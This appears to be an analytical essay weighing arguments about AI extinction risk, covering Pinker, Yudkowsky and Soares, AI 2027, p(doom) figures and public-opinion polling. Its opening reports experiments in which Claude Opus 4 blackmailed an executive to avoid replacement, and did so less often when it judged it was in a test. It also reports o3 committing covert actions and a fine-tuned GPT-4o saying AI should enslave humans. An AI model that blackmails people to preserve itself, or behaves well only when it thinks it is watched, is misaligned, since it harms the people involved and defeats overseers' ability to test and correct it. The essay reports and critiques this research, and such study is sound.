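Several findings bear on the premise that an AI could behave well only while people are testing it. In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models controlled a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test.

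The model behaved well about 93% of the time when it thought it was in a test and 45% of the time when it didn't. These figures are close to the 0.9 and 0.5 in the worked example, where a good result lowered a 20% estimate to 19% and 12% respectively. A good result is much weaker evidence when the model recognizes the test. However, the scenario was contrived and left the model few options other than blackmail, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. A model's stated beliefs may also not be what caused its behavior.

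In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that special training had cut the model o3's rate of forbidden covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. Barnett and colleagues could cite this as a case of finding a problem and patching it. But the training also made the model more likely to recognize a test, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced the covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, noted that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

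Barnett and colleagues also claim that with AI "you do get what you train for". In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because few people would have predicted it from the training data. But the effect almost vanished when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would secretly write bad code, which is closer to the human drives that Barnett and colleagues describe than to an alien mind.

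Alarmed writers suggested that AI models would acquire aims nobody intended and would behave differently when watched. Researchers have found some examples of both, which makes it harder to call the writers' theory untestable. But none of the experiments tests whether a far stronger AI would want to kill people or could do it.

One milestone has counted slightly against Yudkowsky and Soares's warning of disaster. Their book includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, and Kraus points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start of the story. A mathematician and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and no takeover followed. The book offers Sable as an illustration rather than a forecast, and skill in mathematics is only one of Sable's abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also never said how likely disaster was by the time AI reached that level, so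 nobody can work out how much the absence of disaster should count.

### Moving the standard for intelligence

Skeptics who think AI is weak have their own way of avoiding refutation. They name something a machine can't do, and when a machine does it, they say it never required real intelligence and name something else. They have done this with chess, translation and conversation.

In the debate published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker himself asked whether critics who kept finding new blunders in new models would be moving the goalposts. He answered that scientists normally devise new tests as they learn more, and that no single benchmark can settle a scientific question. His answer is right for the question he had in mind, whether human language works the way GPT-3 does. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than GPT-3 needed, so a model might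 pass every test of common sense and still be a poor theory of how children learn language.

Devising another test each time a machine passes the last one is a poor way to answer the question of what AI will be able to do, because a critic who can always do this can never be proved wrong. Aaronson suggested several things to look for by the end of the decade, including whether language models would produce original mathematical proofs. He also noted that Marcus and Alexander had already made concrete bets about 2030, and that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

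Dislike of AI can also distort judgments of its abilities. At the start of 2026 the magazine The Argument reviewed predictions about AI for 2025 and found that the ones based on "vibes" had done strikingly badly. It suggested that people who hate AI tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless, though how well AI works is a separate question from whether one likes it. Unlike claims that no evidence could count against, these predictions could be checked against events.

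### Pinker's forecasts

In the October letter, Alexander held Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 against him. Pinker had said in his own letter that bets should be about verifiable predictions, so it is reasonable to hold him to his own predictions.

Alexander starts in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. Pinker wrote that year, in his *Possible Minds* chapter *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that the AI of the day was "nowhere near achieving general intelligence" and worked only on tasks that required no stepwise or abstract reasoning. This was a fair description of the systems of 2019, and he did not claim that later ones would be the same. He added that no AI program had yet "made a move toward taking over the lab". That was true, but those programs couldn't have done so whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so this was not evidence either way. Barnett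 and colleagues make a similar argument about much more capable systems, where it is somewhat stronger.

According to Alexander, Pinker guessed in 2022 that each larger GPT would not avoid the blunders of the one before. Pinker's actual words were "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and his reason was that huge amounts of training data could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. His doubt was mistaken. GPT-4 avoided many of the blunders, and by Alexander's account a recent OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Pinker had also written that even success would not show that GPT was approaching general intelligence, a concept he considers meaningless, so GPT's success could not count against his larger view.

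The 2023 statement comes from a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* Pinker had asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon, and it answered that this was not specified. Alexander quotes Pinker as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially" above a picture of AI's rapid progress, but omits the words that follow, "but it will improve." Alexander should have included them, because they contradict the accusation that Pinker thought AI would get no better.

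Whether Pinker was wrong about "exponentially" depends on the measure of progress. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every seven months, which is exponential growth. But Pinker had not named a measure, so he could choose a different one.

Two other predictions in the Harvard Gazette interview are much harder to refute. Pinker expected models to make fewer silly mistakes but thought that, "given the infinite possibilities", some would remain. A single blunder a year would confirm this. He also said that we will probably always have devices that surpass humans at some challenges and not at others. A machine that surpassed people at everything would refute him, but one that surpassed them at everything except comforting a child would not. Such a machine could still be dangerous.

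Pinker's record is mixed, and not quite what Alexander says it is. Pinker made some predictions that could be proved wrong, and the one from 2022 was. His main claim, that there is no such thing as general intelligence for a machine to have more of, has hardly changed since 2018. Collier complains that Yudkowsky keeps reaching the same conclusion from different facts, and that complaint could also apply to Pinker.

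### "AI as Normal Technology"

The most systematic skeptical essay of recent years is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, may have enormous effects, but that these will arrive over decades, because inventing a method is much quicker than building products with it and getting hospitals, courts and factories to change how they work. They also expect people to keep control, partly because much of human work will be supervising AI.

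Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and how fast it spreads is useful, but it also makes their view hard to refute with news about AI's abilities. If an AI proves a famous theorem, they can say that proving theorems is not deployment. In terms of the odds formula, they expect impressive results whether or not they are right, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect friendly chatbots either way. The word "normal" is also broad if it covers something as disruptive as electricity.

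"AI as Normal Technology" does make some claims that could turn out to be false. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a public contest between AI models and skilled forecasters that could settle the first prediction, though people could still argue over what "meaningfully" means. The paper also predicts that AI will spread slowly, over decades. That would take longer to test, but a few years in which AI took over most office work would count heavily against it.

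In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI with the full range of human abilities, if developed and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. Such a system would therefore refute Narayanan and Kapoor's skeptical essay, "AI as Normal Technology", but the statement does not explain how to recognize one without another argument over definitions.

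Narayanan and Kapoor called their own position a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence and predictions support one another. Sigal Samuel, a journalist at *Vox*, applied the same idea to both sides, although her headline, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, mentions only the doomers. She compared the two stories to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She found Yudkowsky and Soares alarmingly compelling when she read them, and then found the other side compelling too, but she could hardly hold both views in mind at once. She took this as a sign that she was looking at two worldviews rather than two sets of arguments.

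The odds formula explains part of Samuel's experience. Two people who disagree about how likely a dangerous AI is to behave well can see the same test, both reason correctly and still disagree. They can still argue productively, because they disagree about a particular probability, and experiments with models that recognize tests bear on it. Samuel herself recommends picking each story apart to look for a faulty assumption or a hidden value, which is possible only if the parts can be judged separately.

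### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, a good deal depends on who has to supply it, and skeptics usually say the alarmed must. The title of daveshap's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* repeats a phrase that the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized and Andreessen has also relied on. Probability theory supports the principle, because a claim that starts at one in a thousand needs far stronger evidence than one that starts at even odds, but it doesn't determine where a claim should start.

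Each side sets its starting assumption by choosing what to compare AI with. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions, so far wrong, that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilization. Barnett and colleagues compare AI with cars and planes, which people made safer by using them. Both comparisons make extinction seem the extraordinary claim. Bostrom's comparison of AI and humans to humans and gorillas has the opposite effect.

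Palladium's list is better evidence about some dangers than about others. If overpopulation had caused mass starvation, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so the failure of that prediction is a good reason to distrust similar ones. But no one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so any list of past extinction forecasts will consist entirely of failures, however great the danger was.

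Skeptics tend to want the alarmed to show that catastrophe is likely, while the alarmed want someone to show that it is unlikely enough to ignore. Kraus writes that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Price's rule about dangerous failures leads to the same demand. What people should believe and what they should risk are separate questions, so a person can accept that the case for doom is unproven and still think that a company should have to show its next model is safe.

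The amount of evidence required should depend on the proposal. If a precaution costs a thousandth of what a disaster would cost, it is worth taking to remove a risk of more than one in a thousand. Asking companies to let outsiders test their models costs little, so it requires only modest evidence of danger. Monitoring anyone in the world who owns more than eight advanced chips would cost vastly more, so Yudkowsky and Soares need to make a correspondingly stronger case for it. Companies, likewise, should provide more evidence of safety for a system that will run a power grid than for one that suggests recipes.

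In 2019 Pinker conceded that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and his advice was "Don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they would require builders to prove beforehand that a planned machine isn't a Doomsday Computer, while Pinker would want some evidence that it is.

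## Stories, analogies and probability figures

Yudkowsky and Pinker disagree about who has the burden of proof, but neither has much direct evidence about extinction. Writers on both sides therefore use stories, analogies and probability figures. These help readers think about something that has never happened, but they can also make a claim look better supported than it is.

### Why detail convinces

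The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. For example, one prediction might be that an old well will make someone ill this year, and another that a storm will wash waste from a pig farm into the well and make someone ill this year. The second sounds more convincing because it explains how the illness would happen. But it is less probable, because the first comes true whenever the second does, and the well could also make someone ill in other ways. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

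Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy and had joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In all, 85% chose the second option. When other students rated each statement separately, 82% still made the mistake of rating the second as more probable, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

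*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* disputes that these people reasoned badly. It points out that the experimenters might know more about Linda than the participants do, so participants could treat the wording of the options as a clue.

Two other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman are closer to essays about AI. In April 1982 they asked some students how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the next year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. That July they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group put the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the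 probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47%.

Each person in these two experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The earthquake may have reminded people of a danger that those who saw the other version had overlooked, in which case their 2.2% estimate for a flood was too low. Similarly, someone who has never imagined how a machine could take over may reasonably think a takeover more likely after reading a plausible account of one. It would be a mistake to think that particular account more likely than a takeover by any means. Tversky and Kahneman accept that a scenario can show an outcome is feasible, but warn against relying on scenarios to judge how probable it is. They give the example of a lawyer whose guess at a motive makes the case more coherent but can only lower its probability.

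### *AI 2027* and its dates

The most widely discussed story about AI is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models speed up its research until, by the end of 2027, they surpass people at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI exterminates humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The team wrote the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging, and his coauthors credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

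*AI 2027* describes itself as a best guess and as "one of many possible futures". Both descriptions can be true, because the most likely of a thousand detailed stories may still be very unlikely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says that a detailed scenario gives people a specific hypothesis to examine even if it is improbable. That is a good reason to use the scenario to find questions worth asking, but it does not make the scenario evidence that catastrophe is likely.

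AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. But the story also includes details like OpenBrain's annual revenue of $35 billion and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington, and someone who reads it quickly will probably remember the protest rather than the warnings.

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described AI 2027 as a "detailed fictional scenario" within a week of its publication. Some later coverage treated it as a firm prediction with a date, a reading that the year in its title probably encouraged. An *Inc.* headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland objects that the authors were never confident about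 2027. He adds that several newspapers compared the year the authors had once thought most likely with a later median, which exaggerated how much the authors' views had changed. He concedes that the authors had not reported their earlier medians prominently.

The post also gives the two forecasters' medians over time. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will match or surpass top human experts at virtually everything.

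| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When *AI 2027* appeared, its timeline was therefore already faster than both medians. In the race ending, AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030, but Lifland thought at the time that AI would probably not even match the experts by then.

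During 2026 the forecasts moved back toward the timeline in the AI 2027 story. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

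The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of them now think AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

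METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new dates depend heavily on an uncertain number. The forecasters' model had also done badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Lifland and colleagues report this failure openly and suggest reasons for it. They also tried simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This is reasonable evidence that AI research is speeding up, but it is not evidence about whether the resulting machines would kill anyone.

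In *Quillette*, Pinker's use of the race ending shows how easily readers can confuse a story with a general forecast. After quoting the passage about biological weapons and drones, he writes that the doomsday forecast is "not just a thought experiment", because Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He compares this with Marco Rubio's lower chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. But Alexander's estimates cover every way AI might kill everyone. The chance that it will happen in mid-2030, with a chemical spray to trigger the infections and drones to hunt the survivors, must be far smaller, so mocking those details does little to refute the general claim.

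Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, similarly summarizes the November forecast and then quotes the same passage as a more colorful description of "this scenario", although the forecast was about when AI would reach certain abilities. The scenario's engaging style is partly responsible for such readings. By its own account, the scenario wasn't written to reach any particular ending, but the style makes it easy to quote without its warnings, and easy to ridicule.

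### Chains and routes

Skeptics often argue that catastrophe requires a long chain of events. If it requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁵, or 33%. An alarmed writer can instead list separate routes to catastrophe. If there are six independent routes, each with only a 5% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁶, or 74%, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one.

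According to Tversky and Kahneman, imagining scenarios leads people to judge an outcome that needs a series of likely steps more probable than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. A reader may therefore overestimate the risk of a catastrophe that an author narrates step by step, and underestimate the risk of one that could happen in many mundane ways.

Both calculations also depend on how the events are related. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance considered separately, the chance that all five happen could be as high as 80%, provided the same facts would make them all happen. If each of the six routes has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens could be only 5% if they would all happen together, or 30% if no two could.

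A writer can often get the desired answer by choosing how to divide the question. Splitting the five steps into ten, and giving each a generous 80%, lowers the result from 33% to 11%. Listing twelve independent routes rather than six raises it from 26% to 46%. A writer can also list ways humanity might survive: progress stalls, governments ban the machines, the machines turn out to be harmless, or people catch the dangerous ones in time. The chance of disaster is 66% if each of these four has a 90% chance of failing once those before it have failed, and 6% if each has a 50% chance.

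Alarmed writers also multiply chains of probabilities. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger from power-seeking AI before 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%. A year later he said his estimate had risen above 10%. Small revisions could produce such a change, because raising each of the first five numbers by about a seventh, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the result. The final figure is therefore much less certain than any one of the steps, but the breakdown is still useful because a critic can say which of the six numbers is wrong.

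Alexander reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Book Review*, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls the objection about chained assumptions reasonable, but replies that it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. He doesn't show the calculation, and choosing such probabilities is less hard than he suggests. With five steps, a result of 5–10% requires about 55–63% for each step, and a skeptic who gives each step 40% ends up with 1%. His point does count against extreme confidence, though, because a skeptic would have to give each of the five steps about 6% to reach one in a million.

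### The comparisons each side chooses

An analogy supports a conclusion only if the two cases are alike in the respects that matter to it. Alarmed writers compare training an AI to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life, while training adjusts every part of the network that produces an AI's behavior. They prefer to compare training to upbringing, and say that someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will predictably think so too. This is a fair objection to the evolution analogy, but their example is awkward because medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin, and their bankers still became skilled at disguising it.

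The comparison with a more advanced species shows that a modest advantage in intelligence can give one species power over another. Yudkowsky and Soares turn it into a parable, which Alexander quotes in his review. Gods compete by designing species, and when the god of the apes claims to have nearly won, the others object that apes have no armor, claws or poison. The parable is charming, but readers already know that the apes will win, so every objection sounds foolish before they have considered it. It also leaves out that people build AI systems, test them and control their electricity supply, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable control over humans.

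The comparison with nuclear weapons fits a race between governments better than it fits the problem of controlling the technology. A country that wants a bomb needs rare material and large factories, while anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it. Making Science Public (2024), a blog about the language of science, quotes a critic who says that rules modeled on those for nuclear weapons would not stop people from building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition. The comparison is more useful for hardware than for software, because advanced chips are hard to make and controlling them might work somewhat like controlling uranium.

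Skeptics prefer to recall past panics about technology, such as early fears of railways and radio. These examples show that harmless things can frighten people. But people were also right to worry about asbestos and leaded gasoline, so a list of only false alarms shows little about whether the next alarm will be false.

Failed prophecies are a more serious problem for the alarmed, and some of them admit it. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Valentine (2025) worried that talk of doom might resemble a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. Valentine expected people to say in 2028 that the dates had been slightly too early but that human-level AI was still just around the corner. Valentine proposes that the alarmed seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in 2025. The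 *AI 2027* forecasters' median dates did slip later for a while, as Valentine described, before moving earlier again in 2026. The proposal is admirable, but Valentine admits not knowing exactly what would count as the same situation, and people still afraid in 2028 will probably feel that a great deal has changed.

### February 2020 and electricity

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published the essay "Something Big Is Happening", which drew tens of millions of views on X. He asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people worried about a virus overseas and most carried on as usual, and argued that AI had reached the same stage. The essay is mainly about jobs rather than extinction, but other alarmed writers use the same comparison. Skeptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor more often compare AI to electricity.

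| Comparison | Features that carry over | Features that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic in February 2020 | Something that keeps doubling looks small until late. Some specialists noticed before the public did. Preparing early was cheaper. | Doctors in Wuhan could already count the dead. Earlier epidemics had shown how such viruses spread. The virus had no benefits, and no company decided when to release the next version. |
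| Electricity | It was useful in nearly every industry. Factories had to reorganize before they gained much from it. Early systems injured people, and engineers learned from the accidents. | It needed new wires in every building, while AI reaches people over existing networks. Electricity did not design better generators. A generator does not make plans or recognize a safety test. |

Shumer's comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks a danger must be imaginary because most people ignore it, but it is weak evidence that the danger is real, because he chose a case in which the worried people were right. Many people also worried about swine flu in 2009, which was milder than officials had feared. Alexander is more careful in his review. He recalls that the media dismissed fears of COVID as speculative, but also that governments forcibly sterilized millions of people to prevent an overpopulation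 disaster that did not arrive.

Skeptics use the history of electricity to support two claims. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue that AI will spread slowly, while Barnett and colleagues list electricity among the technologies that became safer through use. Both claims depend on AI remaining something that people install and improve. According to Williams, people who expect AI to take over that work already accept that electricity took decades to change how people live. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, such as METR's, would do more to settle the disagreement than further history of electricity.

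### Metaphors and policy

The choice of comparison may also affect laws. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, identified five stages at which metaphors can matter, from how engineers develop a technology to how legislators and courts respond to it. He also collected 55 analogies for AI and, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasize.

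The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of Maas's examples of metaphors for AI, including "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology". He considers neither strictly right or wrong. But an official who thinks of AI as a strategic asset will naturally want to keep it from rivals, while one who thinks of it as an enabling technology will want more businesses to use it. A lawmaker who sees AI as an agent may ask what it wants, while one who sees it as a product is likely to ask who pays when it fails.

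It is hard to show that a metaphor caused a law. An official who already wants export controls has good reason to call AI a strategic asset, so the policy may come before the metaphor. Maas's advice to choose such terms carefully is sensible either way, because a metaphor can bring a policy into a discussion before anyone has argued for it.

### What a p(doom) adds

People who worry about AI often ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A number is more informative than a phrase such as "a serious risk", which may mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another. It also lets people compare the danger with the cost of a precaution.

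Two probability figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event over the same period. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would keep people from living normally, whether because they were dead or enslaved or because a major war had started. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Alexander's estimates, as Pinker reports them, are for extinction with no date specified. Because the three men were estimating different things, their figures can't be used to rank how worried they are.

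The main objection to p(doom) is that it presents a feeling as a measurement. Shermer advertised his November interview with Pinker by asking where "those precise-sounding estimates of our odds of extinction come from". A weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain is based on records of many similar days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about a fifth of the days with that forecast. There are no such records for human extinction, and nobody can check the estimates in this way. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasters have neither a record of comparable events nor a tested theory from which to calculate the risk. That leaves personal judgment, which they considered too unreliable to guide policy.

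Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has some sympathy for this argument, although she worries about existential risk and strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they contain some information, because strict rules help people with different starting opinions to agree. But agreement comes slowly under such rules. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that anything like a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form. A government that waits for that standard of proof could act too late, even if it is right to distrust every p(doom).

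The usual reply to the objection is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid making a judgment. A minister who rejects safety tests as too speculative has in effect decided that the risk is too small to justify them. A columnist who calls extinction preposterous has given it a very low probability without saying how low. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% is as much a personal judgment as Hubinger's, so skeptics who object to Hubinger's figure should also object to LeCun's.

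This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't show that a single figure is the best way to express a judgment. Someone who thinks the probability is "anywhere from 0.1% to 30%" would mislead people by saying 5%. Giving the whole range would be better, along with asking whether the decision depends on where in that range the probability falls. A precaution that takes few resources may be worth taking even at the bottom of the range.

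Readers can also fail to grasp what a probability figure means. Wennerberg presumes the researchers are sincere but complains that Hubinger announced his figure like a fun fact and that Shlegeris's post buried the danger in dry qualifications. A 20% chance that ordinary life will end within a year is slightly worse than the odds in Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A flat tone is no evidence against such a figure, since doctors often deliver terrible odds calmly, but doctors can usually explain where the odds come from. When a researcher gives only a number, listeners have little to judge it by except the researcher's manner.

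## Effects on public opinion and policy

Figures such as Hubinger's and stories such as *AI 2027* now reach large audiences. It is hard to tell whether they change what people believe or what governments do, because other news about AI arrives at the same time. Researchers have run several experiments that avoid this problem by showing different people different messages in the same week.

### Testing the messages

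In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly drawn messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

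Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "worst" votes from its "best" votes and divide by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this survey appeared about 3,500 times, so one with 1,050 best votes and 700 worst votes would score 10%. Making people choose is useful because those who rate warnings one at a time tend to call all of them important.

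Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff also measures only how messages compare with one another. Every question produces one best vote and one worst vote, so the scores of all the messages must average about zero. Some theme has to score below zero even if every message would have led people to call. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that read no messages, and they did not check whether anyone signed or called. Their survey is good evidence that Americans find warnings about jobs more compelling than warnings about extinction, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion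 that such risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower the theme's average considerably. This happened with mental health, where people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that line, the theme's average rose to zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have done better, though probably not as well as the messages about jobs.

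All four authors work in advocacy, communications or policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, and the other two work for a communications agency and a think tank. Messages about extinction did worst, but the authors believe in that danger and write in a footnote that early warnings of it had moved them to act. They therefore had little reason to want this result. They had more reason to welcome the conclusion that the cause needs a different kind of campaign, since campaigns are their profession.

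They offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first is the weakest because it rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing opinions. About twenty laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory and did not find the effect.

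Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms and then press for laws that would also help against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They admit that such a campaign could stall after winning age limits for chatbots, but they don't discuss another risk. If the public learns that a group talks about children because that topic polls better than extinction, people may start to wonder what else the group has chosen for its effect.

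### What people say and what they do

People may be wrong about what would move them to act. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries on competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made people less willing to take part in political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions.

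This raises doubts about the advice to campaign on jobs. The two results could both be right, because the most compelling of 18 messages may still not move anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Result |
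|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about extinction with no headlines | Ratings of AI's risks | AI seemed more capable of causing an existential catastrophe |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes with one another | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Jobs and children did best, extinction worst |
| *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* | Political narratives about AI and the economy | Policy preferences and political engagement | Preferences shifted, engagement fell |

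The three studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. People can rate the danger of extinction higher after reading about it, as Hoes and Gilardi found, and still be more willing to sign a petition about another issue. None of the studies measured whether warnings of extinction lead people to act.

Campaigns also test messages, and they have less reason to care whether the messages are true. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, showed respondents a political ad script claiming that AI is "projected to eliminate 75 percent of our jobs" within five years, then measured how far it moved them toward Democratic candidates. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objects that the figure has no credible basis and accuses the firm of "optimizing disinformation". ITIF is a think tank that takes money from technology companies, but its objection is easy to assess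 because a forecast that large needs a source. The test may show that a frightening number moves voters, but it can't show that an honest one would work as well.

### The resignation thread

Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 is the most widely seen warning about AI to date. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private. He also wrote that he was optimistic about agreements between American companies, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

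*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September, though views don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

Better evidence of an effect comes from Blue Rose Research, which also uses MaxDiff and regularly asks Americans to choose the most important issues facing the country. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in December 2025 (Blue Rose Research, 2026) and 30th of 40 in March 2026 (*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, 2026), although its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. Johnston reports that after the thread, the firm's polling suggested AI had gained more public importance in a week than in the previous year.

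A jump that large within a week is unlikely to be part of a slow trend, so something that week probably caused it. But a week that began with Coxon's thread would also have included an essay by Amodei, an angry reply from the president and a great deal of television coverage, and the poll can't separate their effects. Even after a rapid gain, AI may still rank well below the cost of living as a public concern.

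Other polls that autumn found widespread worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A computer scientist at the university added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, put the share at 64%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

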